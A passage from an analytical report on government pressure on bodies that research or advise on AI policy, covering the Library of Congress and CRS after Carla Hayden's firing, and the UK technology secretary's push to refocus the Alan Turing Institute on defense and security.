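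Members of Congress were alarmed partly because of the records CRS holds. An expert quoted in The Week's *Is Trump trying to take over Congress?* said that CRS has a record of the questions members have asked over the past 50 years. A White House with access to that record could learn, for example, which senators had asked how to restrict the military's use of AI. The Constitution protects members from being questioned in court about these exchanges. Hope O'Keeffe, a former lawyer at the Library of Congress, warned that CRS would be much less useful and trustworthy if the administration could shape its answers (remarks reproduced in infoDOCKET's *President Fires Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden*, 2025).

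House Democrats asked for an investigation into whether DOGE or anyone else in the executive branch had sought the Library of Congress's data, including CRS's correspondence, according to the Chicago Crusader's *Firing of first Black Librarian of Congress sparks calls for an investigation*. The request is not evidence that anyone gained access, but the fear of it could still do harm if it made members of Congress reluctant to ask CRS for help.

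The two branches also disputed who could run the Library in the meantime. The law on filling vacancies in the executive branch does not clearly cover an institution that serves Congress, and many members of Congress argued it did not apply. Robert Newlen, Hayden's deputy, took over under the Library's own rules, as Publishers Weekly's *U.S. Executive and Legislative Branches Battle at the LoC* (2025) reported. He was still acting Librarian when he testified to senators in 2026. GAO avoided a similar dispute because its law specifies who takes over.

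The December spending bill would have a congressional committee, rather than the president, choose the Librarian of Congress, according to *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR* (Nehls, 2026). Senator Chuck Schumer had called for a similar change after the firing. If the bill passes, CRS will be better protected than it was before. The bill does not provide the roughly $5 million the Library wanted for an AI system to help CRS's analysts.

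### A British minister changes an institute's subject

The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015, is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It relies heavily on public money, including a £100 million grant in 2024, though the government describes it as independent. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to its chair asking the institute to put defense and national security first. He suggested new leadership and made further investment depend on "delivery of the vision" set out in his letter, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*.

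Kyle wanted to choose which questions the Alan Turing Institute studied. His demand does not fit neatly into either kind of pressure, because he did not object to a particular finding and was not trying to save money. He wrote that the institute should keep the funding it needed to reform. American sponsors routinely choose the questions for their federally funded centers, but the Turing had worked on health and the environment as well as security, and had lately published more on ethics and responsible AI.

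Within months the institute had a new program and its chief executive, Jean Innes, had left. Kyle probably had more influence on what replaced the institute's research projects than on how many ended. In April, three months before the letter, the institute's chief scientist had said that only 22 of its 104 projects would continue, which would have ended 82. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* credited the letter with a transformation in which a similar number, 78, closed, finished or moved elsewhere.

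He also had reasons to intervene. The government's research funding agency had found in 2024 that the institute's leadership structure needed to change, and 93 employees had signed a letter of no confidence in its leaders. A government spokesperson argued that ministers who pay for an institute should have "some kind of input on its future". In *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, Packer quoted an employee who replied that a single focus was "too narrow" for a national institute, since AI is useful for many national priorities.

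UKRI, which funds the Alan Turing Institute, largely sided with the minister in 2026. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praised the institute's science but called its value for money "not yet satisfactory" and recommended a single mission focused on resilience, security and defense. It also recommended bringing back outside scientific advice and scrutiny, which would give the institute's researchers some protection from future ministerial intervention. By the end of November a further review had found "positive progress", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

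George Williamson now leads the institute. In October he argued that Britain needs its own AI because foreign suppliers could cut off access to theirs (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). This is close to what Kyle had asked for, though Williamson could easily have reached that view on his own.

### Whether the pressure changed work on AI

The Turing Institute is the clearest example of AI research changing under government pressure. Its new work includes tools to protect energy, transport and water systems from cyberattacks, and it plans closer partnerships on AI security. This may be good for research on some of the most serious risks, but it is less promising for research on how the government uses AI on its citizens, because a defense ministry has little reason to request it.

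Two publications offer some reassurance about GAO and CRS, because both contained facts that were awkward for the administration. GAO published its report on DOD's understaffed responsible AI office while the House was trying to cut GAO's budget. CRS published Sayler's paper on the Anthropic dispute ten months after Hayden's dismissal.

MITRE is harder to judge because JoJack's account names the agencies that cancelled its contracts and gives the total value, but doesn't describe the work, some of which may have involved AI. MITRE has kept updating ATLAS, but ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks and contains no criticism of any agency.

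Publications are a poor guide to self-censorship. If an analyst at a federally funded center decides not to propose a study of a sponsor's AI weapons, or a senator decides not to send CRS a question, there is no draft to compare with a final version. Anonymous surveys of analysts and congressional staff could at least show whether they have become more cautious since 2025.
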